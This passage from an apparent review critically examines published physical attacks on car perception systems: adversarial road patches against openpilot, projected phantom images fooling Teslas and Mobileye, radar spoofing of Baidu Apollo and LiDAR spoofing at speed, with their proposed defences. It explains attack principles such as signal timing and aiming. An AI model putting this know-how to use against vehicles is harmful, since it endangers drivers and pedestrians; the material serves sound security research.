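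The boxes may be part of the reason the Camry didn't brake. The workshop paper acknowledges that they were smaller than the objects in the crash tests it cites, and cardboard reflects radar much less strongly than a car's metal body. The researchers could have checked this by driving the Camry straight at the boxes without an attack. If it had braked, the swerve would probably explain why it didn't brake in the attack runs. If it hadn't, the boxes were a poor test of emergency braking. The ten normal runs can't show which is true, because the boxes were never in the car's path.

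In the experiment, none of the Camry's safety features reliably stopped it from following a bad steering decision into a low-speed collision with a light roadside object. The result doesn't show how those features would respond to an oncoming truck, or how often a real patch would cause such a decision.

### Where the "100% collision rate" comes from

The study's abstract reports a 100% collision rate "in different scenarios", including with emergency braking. This combines the simulator results with the ten runs in the Camry:

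| Test | Source of the lane output | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Digital patch in real footage | A calculated vehicle position | Reached the lane line in at least 78 of 80 scenarios |
| Simulator, highway | Digital patch in a virtual scene | A simulated car | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
| Simulator, local road | Digital patch in a virtual scene | A simulated car | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
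| Toyota Camry | Saved outputs from the simulator | A real car | 10 collisions in 10 runs |

The simulator run counts come from the study's results table. The text describes 18 starting positions with ten repeats of each, which would make 180 runs per scenario instead. The rate is 100% either way.

Only the last row involves emergency braking, so that part of the claim rests on ten runs with one car, at one speed, with one type of obstacle. Even if we treat the runs as independent trials, ten collisions out of ten are compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the runs appear to have replayed a single attack, so they show how consistently the Camry responded to the same bad data. They don't test whether a patch would reliably produce that data on different roads.

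Multiplying or averaging the 97.5% and the 100% would also not give a valid estimate of the overall risk, because the first is the share of scenarios in which a car's calculated path reached a lane line, and the second is the share of runs in which a car hit something close to its lane.

### The counterpart for speed: cruise control

In *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021), Guo, Dipalma and colleagues attacked openpilot's speed control instead of its steering. They used a patch that looked like an advertisement on the truck ahead to make the following car accelerate into the truck.

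Cruise control in openpilot uses a camera and radar. The radar measures distance and speed accurately but cannot tell whether an object is a vehicle, so the software relies on the camera for that. If the camera network's confidence that there is a vehicle ahead falls below 0.5, openpilot discards the detection. Otherwise, it looks for a matching radar object and compares the distance to the vehicle with a safe distance:

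safe distance = 1.8 × v − 1.8 × (u − v) + (v² − u²) / (2 × 9.81) + 4

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second, and the result is in metres. When both travel at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), the safe distance is about 36 metres. The patch attacked both stages by lowering the network's confidence and making the truck seem further away than it was.

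In the published example, the truck slowed down from 40 mph and the car behind at first slowed too. The patch took effect when the gap had shrunk to 22.5 metres. The car began to accelerate 2.5 seconds later and hit the truck 7.1 seconds after that. For part of the approach the software detected the truck again, but it overestimated the distance and so didn't brake hard. Without the patch, the car stopped about 4 metres behind the truck.

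Guo and colleagues tested the real openpilot software in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the car, truck, patch and road were all simulated. They describe their work as an end-to-end attack on "real-world ACC systems" (adaptive cruise control). Here "end-to-end" means that the simulation ran from the patch to the crash. They present the results as preliminary and give no success rate.

Unlike the Camry test, this one closed the loop for perception. As the simulated car drew closer, the truck grew larger in its camera image, and the new image affected the next decision. The main omission was a safety check, since Guo and colleagues do not report a driver's reaction or emergency braking. Seven seconds of acceleration would give an attentive driver plenty of time to brake. The Camry's failure to brake for the boxes does not show that emergency braking would fail here, because a truck straight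 ahead is a much easier target for it than a box at the roadside.

A later study of cruise control, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, 2025), accounted for both driver intervention and emergency braking. Zhou added the attack to the camera images digitally while the system was running, and the evaluation used a real vehicle, a driving dataset and a simulator with openpilot. Zhou reports that the attack caused hazards far more often than earlier methods, but also stresses the role of drivers and basic safety features in preventing attacks.

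## Steering and braking: projected images and production cars

A team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel showed false images to the live cameras of a moving Tesla, whereas the Toyota's camera in the dirty road patch study was never exposed to the attack. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Ben Nassi, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, reports that the car braked for a picture of a person projected onto the road and stopped for a stop sign that flashed up in an advertisement. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) In an earlier round of the research, projected lane lines led the car into the oncoming lane.

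Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call these images phantoms. On their project website, *Phantom of the ADAS*, which has the same title as the paper, they define a phantom as a visual object without depth that a driver-assistance system perceives as real. It can be projected or shown on a screen. Unlike the dirty road patch, it is an ordinary picture of a person, car or sign, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the car's neural networks.

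### Three trials with a moving Tesla

All three trials used a Tesla Model X. In two, the car's Autopilot computer was hardware version 2.5, the same generation as in the Model S that followed the stickers. In the third, it was the newer hardware 3.

| | Projected person | Projected lane lines | Stop sign on a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot hardware | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Functions on | Cruise control, possibly Autosteer | Autopilot | Autopilot |
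| Speed | Set to 18 mph (29 km/h) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Drives described | One | One | One |
| Response | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph | Steered into the oncoming lane | Stopped |

As with the stickers, the published summaries of these trials give no success rate. They also leave out the software version.

For the first trial, the team got permission to close a road and projected the figure of a person onto it. The car showed the figure on its dashboard as an obstacle and braked. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by the university's security research group, Cyber@BGU, says a phantom pedestrian made the Tesla stop. But the team reports that the car slowed only from 18 to 14 mph in its demonstration. That removes about 40% of the car's kinetic energy, and the car could still have hit a real pedestrian at 14 mph.

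The braking may have been so mild because the illusion faded as the car approached. In Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Nassi said the team had to distort the figure so that it looked upright to the car's camera. A picture distorted this way looks right from only one position, and the car was moving. Its headlights would also have washed out the projection at close range. The driver may equally have intervened, or the software may have calculated that a small reduction in speed was enough.

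Shen and colleagues classify the study as full control. The team that ran it mentions cruise control in one place and Autopilot in another when describing the projected-person test, so the car may have been controlling only its speed in that test.

The lane trial is useful mainly because it produced the same kind of error as the sticker trials. A separate team used light instead of stickers on a different Tesla model with the same generation of hardware, so the swerve is less likely to be peculiar to one car or junction. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, reports that the driver then braked and took over, and describes this as exactly what should happen. However, the driver was taking part in an experiment and had every reason to be alert.

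In the third trial in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) used a 42-inch television on a campus road to represent a digital billboard. They added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and switched on Autopilot at the start of the road. The car identified the sign and stopped.

The car may also have stopped because the television itself was blocking its path. *Demo* places the television "in the middle of the road", which could mean halfway along the road or in the car's path. The dashboard showed a stop sign, which supports the team's explanation, but the team could easily have confirmed it by driving past the same advertisement without the sign.

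### How long the sign has to be visible

To find how long a sign had to appear for the Tesla to recognise it reliably, the team showed the car 24 videos on a screen 2 metres in front of it. In the first, a stop sign appeared for one frame at a time, or about 41 milliseconds. Each later video showed it for one frame longer, up to a full second. The car recognised every sign that lasted more than 416 milliseconds, a little under half a second.

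Because the screen was so close, this tested recognition rather than driving. The sign also appeared fewer times in the videos that showed it for longer, from 24 times in the first to once in the last, so the 100% rate is based on few trials at the longest durations.

The project website says that the Tesla in the billboard trial stopped for a sign shown for 125 milliseconds. This is probably a mistake, because *Demo* gives 500 milliseconds, and the WIRED article gives an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) as the time needed to fool another device, the Mobileye 630.

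### Trials in which the device only warned the driver

The Mobileye 630 PRO is a windscreen camera with a small display. It warns of collisions and lane departures and shows the speed limit, but it cannot steer or brake. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, correctly classifies it as Level 0, while Threatpost describes it as Level 2, like Autopilot.

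The researchers fitted the device to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards speed-limit signs projected onto a screen. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. It recognised projected signs at every hour of the day, though most reliably in the evening and at night. In a more realistic demonstration, a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a 30 km/h street, and the device's display changed to 90 km/h.

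The team also projected 21 speed limits that don't normally exist. Its table shows that the device gave no reading for 15 of them, including 27, 43 and 200. The device did read some of the others as similar real limits, such as 69 as 60 and 88 as 80. The team concluded that the device reads such signs as similar real ones instead of ignoring them, but that doesn't hold for most of the signs it tested.

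These tests were open-loop, even though the car was moving. A false speed limit could affect the car only if the driver believed it, and the team did not test whether drivers would believe it.

### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. A projected person reflects no radar, but according to *Demo*, the Tesla treats the phantom as real even when the cameras detect it and the radar does not. The project website suggests that this is "probably" due to a "better safe than sorry" policy.

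Two simple rules show why a manufacturer might choose such a policy. Suppose a car can brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, or only when both do. If the camera misses a share *c* of real obstacles, the radar misses a share *r*, and their errors are independent, the share that the car misses is:

either sensor is enough: c × r

both sensors must agree: c + r − c × r

With invented miss rates of 1% for the camera and 10% for the radar, a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses 0.1% of obstacles, and a car that brakes only when both detect it misses 10.9%. Nassi told WIRED that a system that ignored objects unless other sensors confirmed them would "probably have some accidents". But if either sensor can trigger braking, anyone who can fool the camera can make the car brake.

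Only the projected person provides much evidence about how the Tesla combines its sensors. Radar cannot detect painted lane lines, so the car had nothing to check the projected ones against. Radar also cannot read a stop sign, and if the television reflected radar, the camera and radar readings may not have conflicted.

### What outsiders can learn from a closed system

Several software designs could explain even the braking for the projected person. The software might act on a detection from either the camera or the radar, as the team believes. It might use the camera alone to identify pedestrians and the radar only to refine the distance to vehicles. Or it might give little weight to a missing radar echo, because people reflect radar weakly and the software has to discard many echoes from stationary objects such as bridges and signs.

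Researchers can narrow this down without Tesla's help. They could repeat the drive with the radar blocked, or replace the projection with a dummy that reflects radar and then with one that doesn't. If blocking the radar made no difference, the camera alone would be enough to cause the braking. But the car might detect the blockage and switch to a different mode, and then researchers would learn little about normal driving. Recordings of each sensor's output and how the software used it would be much better evidence, but normally only the manufacturer has them.

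The dashboard shows that the car recognised a person or a sign, but that object may not be the one that triggered the brakes. Even with access to the Autopilot computer, Tencent Keen Security Lab had to infer part of the steering decision from the car's behaviour.

Another approach is to imitate the closed system. SwRI, the Southwest Research Institute in the United States, trained a neural network to approximate a vehicle's vision system from its responses. Images generated with this network made the vehicle's display lose track of a mannequin that it had first identified as a pedestrian. Such an imitation can predict which images will cause errors, but it can't establish why the original fails, because it may reach the same outputs in a different way.

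The evidence that a Model X slowed for a projected person is much stronger than the evidence for why it slowed. The website's wording, which qualifies the explanation with "probably", fits the evidence better than the unqualified statement in *Demo*.

### Attack or design limit?

The researchers and the manufacturers agree that phantoms don't exploit a programming error, but they disagree about whether the manufacturers should do anything about them. The researchers write on the project website that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" and attribute the problem to models that weren't trained to tell real objects from fake ones.

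Ars Technica's *Signs from above* (July 2019) reported a call in which Mobileye's executives reserved the word "spoofing" for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. In their view, the system was right to accept the image of a street sign. They added that this level of recognition would also be enough in semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs, such as satellite positioning, would limit the effect of a false sign.

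The journalist summarized Mobileye's response as no exploit, no vulnerability and no flaw. Threatpost later published almost the same words as a quotation from Mobileye, relayed by the researchers. The wording seems to be the journalist's, so it is weak evidence of how bluntly the company dismissed the work.

Tesla initially declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration by switching on an experimental function for recognising stop signs. The researchers told Threatpost that they had left that demonstration out of their paper, and that the change had not influenced the lane or braking trials. But the later billboard trial did depend on recognising a stop sign, and *Demo* does not say whether the function used had been released.

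In October 2020 Tesla told the researchers that drivers must stay attentive, as it had said about the stickers. Mirsky replied that in practice they don't. An attentive driver can correct a slow drift out of a lane, but can override unexpected braking only after it has begun, and by then a car close behind may be unable to stop. If the sign lasts only half a second, the driver may not even know what happened.

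Charlie Miller, then lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in the WIRED article that such attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars, because LiDAR measures distance regardless of what a picture shows. This is convincing for a person projected onto a flat road, but less so for a sign on a billboard, which is a solid surface, and the car still has to decide whether the sign applies to it. The researchers did not test any car with LiDAR.

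On balance, these were attacks, because someone tried to mislead the car. The car brakes whether or not a programmer made a mistake, though that does affect how to fix the problem. Mobileye's position is reasonable for a device that only informs a driver, but much harder to defend for a car that acts on what it detects.

### A filter for phantom signs

The team's proposed defence, GhostBusters, checks a sign after the detector has found it. Four small neural networks examine the sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their results. A stop sign on a tree trunk, for example, would have the wrong surroundings and surface texture.

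In tests on dashcam images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantom signs at a setting that produced no false alarms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Each check took about 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

Each false alarm could make a car ignore a real stop sign. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,700, at the 95% confidence level. The images came from night drives, and the filter handles signs but not projected people or lane lines. The team tested the filter only as a component.

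### PaniCar: emergency lights on recorded video

Five years later, several of the same researchers studied the opposite error, in which a camera system fails to detect a real object. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, and asked whether flashing lights could make an object detector miss the vehicle carrying them. An attacker could use such lights deliberately, but any police car or ambulance can produce the same effect by accident.

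In one experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. The researchers ran four widely available object detectors on the video. While the lights were off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors fell below 0.4 at times. The effect occurred mainly in the dark.

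These detector experiments were open-loop, meaning that no car drove itself, and the only part of the Tesla they tested was its camera. Feldman and colleagues write in their abstract that they assessed "seven commercial ADASs", but they ran public detectors on footage from those systems' cameras. They acknowledge that they had no access to Tesla's detector and that their findings may differ from the real causes of the crashes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause.

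The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. This is evidence that the problem exists in real cars, but not that the fluctuation described in *PaniCar* explains it. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, though it appreciated being informed.

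### Newer production cars

No published driving test appears to have used projected images on a production car newer than the hardware 3 Model X. Recent work uses other set-ups. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* includes an attack that projects false lane lines onto a test track. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses flat images drawn to look solid from the car's viewpoint, and reports success rates of up to 100% in the CARLA simulator at speeds of 20 to 50 mph.

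The simulated attack worked best when the car was 7 to 8 metres from the image. At 50 mph a car covers that distance in about a third of a second, so even hard braking would slow it by only about 6 mph before it reached the image. A high success rate at that range is therefore weak evidence of how violently a real car would react.

Current Teslas may be more or less vulnerable to projected images than those tested in 2020. Feldman and colleagues note that the industry is moving towards systems that rely on cameras without radar or ultrasonic sensors. A car without radar has one less way to detect that a projected person is not a solid object. But newer software may be better at judging depth from a moving camera, which would help it recognise a flat image on the road. Repeating the 2020 trials on a current car, with and without the projection, would show which effect is larger.

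## Steering, throttle and braking: false radar objects and a research car

Only Tesla could see how the Model X's software had used each sensor, so outsiders could not establish why the car slowed for a projected person. Researchers with their own test car can choose the software and read its outputs. For *Who Is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) used a Lincoln MKZ at the University at Buffalo that ran Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They sent false signals to the car's radar to make Apollo brake, change lane or stay where it was.

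Shen and colleagues cite the study as one of their two examples of full control. The study's published paper doesn't support that label, because a person operated the car's controls, following Apollo's decisions.

### How radar measures distance and speed

An automotive radar transmits chirps, short radio signals whose frequency rises at a steady rate. A chirp bounces off an object and comes back after a delay:

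delay = 2 × distance / c

Here c is the speed of light, and the 2 accounts for the trip there and back. By the time the echo arrives, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. It mixes the two signals and measures the difference, known as the beat frequency. If the chirp sweeps through a bandwidth B in a time T, then:

distance = beat frequency × c × T / (2 × B)

Sun and colleagues give the example of a chirp that sweeps through 300 MHz in 30 microseconds. The echo from an object 27 metres away returns after 180 nanoseconds. In that time the transmitted frequency rises by 1.8 MHz, which is the beat frequency for that distance.

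Movement changes the frequency of the echo as well. For an object straight ahead, the change, called the Doppler shift, is:

Doppler shift = 2 × relative speed × transmitted frequency / c

At 60 GHz, a closing speed of 10 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by 4 kHz. In a single chirp, this would look like a change in distance of only 6 centimetres. The radar therefore sends many chirps and measures how the echo's phase, or position within the wave cycle, changes from one chirp to the next. It works out direction by comparing the signals at several receiving antennas.

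### Why a false return can look like a vehicle

The radar outputs a point cloud, a set of points that each have a distance, direction and speed. The basic measurement doesn't show whether a car reflected the signal or a transmitter sent it, so a signal with the right form and timing registers as an object.

A single false point is unlikely to affect the driving for long. Apollo tracks objects by matching new detections to existing tracks, so a false vehicle has to persist and move plausibly. Its distance and speed also have to agree, so if it appears to come 5 metres closer every second, its Doppler shift should correspond to a closing speed of 5 metres per second. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, demonstrated with a hardware prototype that an attacker could falsify distance and speed at once while keeping the motion realistic for a vehicle.

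Sun and colleagues also made real objects appear in the wrong place by overpowering the real echo, so that the radar registered a single object in a different direction. In two of their scenarios, the displaced object appeared 40 metres away and 6 degrees to the side, about 4 metres from its true lane position. At 20 metres, the same angle would move it by only 2 metres, so the angle would have to grow as the car approached to maintain the 4-metre shift.

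The attack equipment stood at the roadside. It worked reliably up to 26 metres from the car and only within about 10 degrees of the direction the radar faced. If it stood 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the car would be within those limits for about 9 metres of road, which takes 2 seconds to cover at 10 mph (16 km/h) but only 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Sun and colleagues expect better hardware to extend the range, but they took their measurements with equipment suited to a slow car.

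### A driver in place of drive-by-wire

The Lincoln had a LiDAR, several cameras and a 60 GHz radar from Texas Instruments. The researchers mounted the radar on the roof because of limits on the cabling, and drove at about 10 mph (16 km/h) in an open parking lot. Each step of a test went as follows:

1. The roadside equipment tracked the Lincoln and sent false signals to its radar.
2. The researchers fed the radar's detections into Apollo.
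3. Apollo discarded objects outside the region that mattered for its path, tracked the others and chose a manoeuvre.
4. In the paper's words, "the driver moves the car according to the decision made by Apollo".
5. The radar recorded the scene from the car's new position, and the process began again.

This test closed the loop through a person. Apollo's decisions influenced where the car went, and the car's movement changed what the radar received. In that respect the test was more realistic than the Toyota experiment, in which the saved lane data stayed the same whatever the car did. But Apollo commanded no actuators, so the test does not meet the survey's definition of either partial or full control. Sun and colleagues do not describe a drive-by-wire system, which would have let Apollo operate the steering, throttle and brakes electronically.

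Using a driver may have changed the results. People need time to read and act on an instruction, and may brake more gently than the software would have. They also can't follow a planner that updates its decision several times a second, so the driver presumably carried out the general manoeuvre rather than each command. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how quickly or how hard the car would have braked under Apollo's control.

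Chunming Qiao of the University at Buffalo co-wrote both works, so the survey may have drawn on unpublished knowledge of the car. But an explicit account of the procedure is better evidence than a label in a survey.

### The five scenarios

| Scenario | False or displaced object | Apollo's decision | Controls the decision called for | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | False object 13 m ahead | Stay still after the light turns green | Brakes | Stationary |
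| Hard braking | False object 27 m ahead, coming closer | Emergency braking | Brakes | 50 km/h |
| Lane change | False object 40 m ahead, coming closer | Slow down, then change lane | Throttle or brakes, and steering | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| Multi-stage | False object approaching from 40.2 to 21.2 m, then a real vehicle displaced | Change into the real vehicle's lane | Steering | Not stated |
| Cruise control | False vehicle approaching from 40 to 22.5 m, then a real stationary obstacle displaced | Slow down, then accelerate | Brakes and throttle | Not stated |

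Sun and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a success rate for any scenario. No scenario ended in a crash, and the collisions described for the last two are predictions of what would have happened next.

The stated speeds also conflict with the 10 mph limit in the parking lot. The braking scenario shows why this matters. To stop before a stationary object, a car needs a deceleration of at least:

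deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

Stopping within 27 metres, the distance to the object, takes a deceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared from 50 km/h. From 10 mph it takes only 0.4, which is very gentle braking, so an emergency stop would make little sense at the Lincoln's real speed. Apollo was probably controlling a virtual car at 50 km/h, using detections from the real radar. The traffic light in the stalling scenario was probably virtual too, since the tests took place in a parking lot. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they combined the virtual scenes with the real drives.

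This makes it hard to tell the physical results from the simulated ones. The general description implies that the car moved in every scenario except stalling, but the main evidence for the lane change is the path Apollo planned, with no measured track of the Lincoln.

The cruise-control scenario has the best evidence of physical movement, because Sun and colleagues plotted the car's speed. The Lincoln reached a steady speed, slowed for the false vehicle and accelerated again after about 15 seconds, when the false vehicle had disappeared. The attackers then shifted the real obstacle's apparent position, and the researchers conclude that the car would have hit it. The speed measurements came from the attackers' tracking radar, and a person operated the pedals.

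The field experiments support the conclusion that false radar objects could make Apollo choose a dangerous manoeuvre when it got its information about obstacles from radar. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the experiments "validate that the attacker can indeed assume control" of the car.

### Why the same false object can cause braking or steering

Apollo's planner compares possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

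total cost = environment cost + obstacle cost

The obstacle cost depends on the distance, d, between the car and the obstacle:

- If d is greater than an outer threshold, the cost is zero.
- If d is between the two thresholds, the cost depends on how far d is from the inner one.
- If d is less than the inner threshold, Apollo applies a collision cost.

A false object in the car's lane can therefore lead Apollo's planner to select the next lane. In the stalling scenario, Apollo waited behind a false object 13 metres away. When the object was more than 15 metres away and a second lane was available, Apollo drove around it. In the lane-change scenario, Apollo first slowed down, then changed lanes once it was close enough to the object.

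So an attacker who wants the car to brake could make it swerve instead, or the other way round, if the false object is at the wrong distance or a free lane is available. A test of the radar alone could not reveal this, because the radar error would be the same in both cases. This is the study's most useful system-level result, and it depends less on who was pressing the pedals than the crash predictions do.

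### What logs add, and what a research car leaves out

The Buffalo researchers could show the false point in the radar data, the resulting obstacle in Apollo and the path Apollo planned. The team with the Model X could observe little more than the dashboard display and the car's movement.

An instrumented car can also record the last stage, the commands sent to the actuators. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study that used mirrors to deceive LiDAR, describes such a test on a car running Autoware, another open-source driving system. A safety driver first made the approaches by hand while the researchers recorded the perception errors, and then the researchers let the software drive. In each run they kept synchronized logs of the detected objects and the throttle, brake and steering signals.

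Records like these can show whether the brake command came before or after the false detection. They can also reveal another cause, such as a real object on the other side of the car. In the Buffalo tests, the driver operated the brakes, so no one could have traced the error from Apollo to the brakes, even with perfect logs.

A research car can also differ from a commercial one in ways that affect the result. The Lincoln's radar worked at 60 GHz, outside the 76–78 GHz range that *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes as in active automotive use. This difference alone would not protect other cars, because the attacks in that study wirelessly created false moving objects on automotive-grade radars in the higher range. The roof mounting may also have mattered, since it gave the radar a different view of the road and the attackers than a front-mounted radar would have had.

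Sensor fusion is a bigger problem, because Sun and colleagues mention only radar detections as input to Apollo, even though the car carried cameras and a LiDAR. If those sensors were not in use, Apollo had no other data to check the false object against. So the Buffalo tests apparently skipped one of the hurdles that Zhang and colleagues describe, which is that the false object has to outweigh the other sensors' data.

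Sun and colleagues write that the industry uses Apollo widely, but a company that builds on Apollo can choose different sensors, fusion rules and safety thresholds, so its cars might brake for the false object, drive around it or ignore it. A trial on a production car avoids this uncertainty because it tests a combination of hardware and software that people drive. But if researchers don't know why the car reacted, they can't predict whether the next software version will react the same way.

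### Later radar tests

Newer attacks need less information about the radar. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the radar's type and signal. The framework in *MadRadar* (2023) estimates the radar's settings during the attack, and can add, remove or move objects in the point cloud. In Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, says the team made false vehicles appear and real ones disappear in real-world experiments.

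Those experiments used physical radar signals, but the reported effect is on the point cloud, so as tests of driving behaviour they are open-loop. A vehicle that disappears from the radar data may still be visible to a camera, and the results don't show whether a car would have hit it.

The published tests of mmSpoof, a device from the University of California San Diego that alters a radar's own signal and reflects it back, also measured false distances and speeds at the radar, not the response of a car under automated control. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, mmSpoof's developers tested it on commercial automotive radars in moving traffic conditions, at ranges of more than 100 metres. This is about four times the range of the Buffalo equipment, which makes an attack at normal road speeds more plausible.

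Researchers at Buffalo have continued to work on radar and other sensors. University at Buffalo (2024) reports that members of Qiao's team had been running tests on an autonomous vehicle for three years, and describes this type of radar as effective but vulnerable. That is a longer record of vehicle testing than the 2021 paper provides, but the vehicle may not have been driving itself in those tests.

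### Two ways to detect false radar signals

Sun and colleagues proposed two defences. The first makes the radar less predictable by randomly varying the phase or starting frequency of its chirps. A real echo carries the same variation, but a false signal based on the usual chirp does not. When they varied the phase, the false object appeared in the radar data as a smear instead of a sharp peak. They showed this in an example but gave no detection rate.

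The second defence looks for statistical differences between normal and false signals. The researchers trained a classifier on 3,000 signals without an attack, then tested it on 3,000 signals with an attack. They report an accuracy of 98.9%, so it missed about 33 of them.

Every test signal came from an attack, so the figure does not measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every signal as false would have scored 100%. At 20 measurements a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an alarm every five seconds on average, and a car that ignored its radar each time could miss a real obstacle. Sun and colleagues do not report testing either defence in the driving scenarios.

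The later reflecting device might also evade the first defence, which checks for random variation in the returning signal. UC San Diego's *team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety* says the device changes the incoming signal almost instantly and sends it back. The random variation would probably return with the signal, much as it does in a real echo.

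## Hiding and inventing obstacles: LiDAR spoofing and a moving vehicle

Some commercial LiDARs already have a defence like the one Sun and colleagues proposed for radar. They randomise the timing of their laser pulses, or mark the pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which tested both older and newer LiDARs on moving vehicles. Takami Sato had also led the dirty road patch study.

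In one experiment, the team hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a car that a person was driving at 60 km/h. In another, they made a self-driving vehicle, limited to 5 km/h, run into an inflatable car.

### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of laser light and times its return:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse must go out and back, so each extra nanosecond adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. The echo from a car 20 metres away returns after 133 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, typically completing 10 to 20 scans a second. Software then looks for groups of points that could be a vehicle or a person.

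As with radar, a stronger false signal can replace the real echo if it has the right wavelength.

### False points and missing points

An injection attack adds points where there is no object. A point appears at the chosen distance only if the false pulse arrives at the right moment after the sensor fires, and a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres. To make the false object appear closer than the attacker's equipment, the attacker has to send the false pulse before the sensor's own pulse reaches the equipment. The attacker therefore has to predict when the sensor will fire and in which direction, which is practically impossible if the sensor's timing is random.

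A removal attack hides a real object. Some versions shift the object's points to a different distance, which requires the same precise timing. Sato and colleagues used a cruder method that doesn't require it, called high-frequency removal (HFR). The attacker sends so many pulses that the sensor records scattered false distances in place of the object's surface, so the detector finds nothing shaped like a car or a person.

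A removal attack also has to last longer than an attack that adds a false object. Sato and colleagues argue that a false object could cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a tracker may discard an object that doesn't persist. A removal attack has to work in scan after scan until the car is too close to stop.

### Why aiming had limited tests to 5 km/h

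Sato and colleagues list eight earlier studies that tested LiDAR spoofing with physical equipment. Only three involved a moving target, and driving software did not control the vehicle in any of them. In *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds* (2024), Suzuki, Sato and colleagues report that the best earlier attack worked only up to 5 km/h.

A roadside spoofer has to find the sensor, follow it and send light into it. Earlier automatic systems looked for the LiDAR in ordinary camera images, where it is too small to recognise from more than a few metres away. When Sato and colleagues trained a detector to do this, it found the sensor every time at 5 metres and never at 10. A car covers 5 metres in 3.6 seconds at 5 km/h, but in 0.3 seconds at 60 km/h, enough for about three LiDAR scans. One earlier team aimed by hand, but its equipment moved alongside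 the target at the same speed.

Keeping the equipment aimed at the sensor is also difficult. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. At close range, the equipment has to turn quickly. If it stands 3 metres from the path of a car travelling at 60 km/h, it has to turn at about 0.3 degrees per second when the car is 100 metres away, but at about 26 degrees per second when the car is 10 metres away.

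The new system found the LiDAR by the laser light the sensor itself gives off, and could start an attack from 110 metres away.

### Who drove in each trial

| Trial | Driver | LiDAR | Speed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | A person | Livox Horizon | 10 to 60 km/h | 4 at each speed | Undetected at least 96% of the time from 20 to 70 m |
| Hide a pedestrian from a sensor that marks its pulses | A person | Hesai AT128 | 10 to 60 km/h | 4 at each speed | Undetected 100% of the time from 40 to 70 m at 60 km/h |
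| Create a false wall | A person | Velodyne VLP-32c | 60 km/h | 4 | About 1,000 false points on average at 20 to 30 m |
| Hide a mock car | Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Up to 5 km/h | Not stated | Vehicle hit the mock car |
| Create a false wall | Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Up to 15 km/h | Not stated | Vehicle stopped |

In the paper's safety statement, Sato and colleagues write that a licensed human "drove the experimental vehicle", but they don't specify which vehicle. They must mean the car in the high-speed trials, because they describe the other vehicle, a PIXKIT, as "actually controlled" by Autoware. They also acknowledge that their test site did not allow them to attack a fast vehicle under software control.

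Keio University (2025), where most of the team is based, announced the work as the first demonstration that an attacker can disable the LiDAR of a fast-moving vehicle from a long distance. This is an accurate description of the high-speed result because it is a claim about the sensor. The paper's title is easier to misread because it combines "Autonomous Driving Vehicle" with "High Speed and Long Distance".

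### A pedestrian hidden from a passing car

For the high-speed trials, the researchers mounted a LiDAR on a car's roof and drove the car along a private road towards a person standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. They ran Livox's object detector on scans from the Horizon and Apollo's on scans from the AT128. The detectors' outputs had no effect on the car, so these tests were open-loop.

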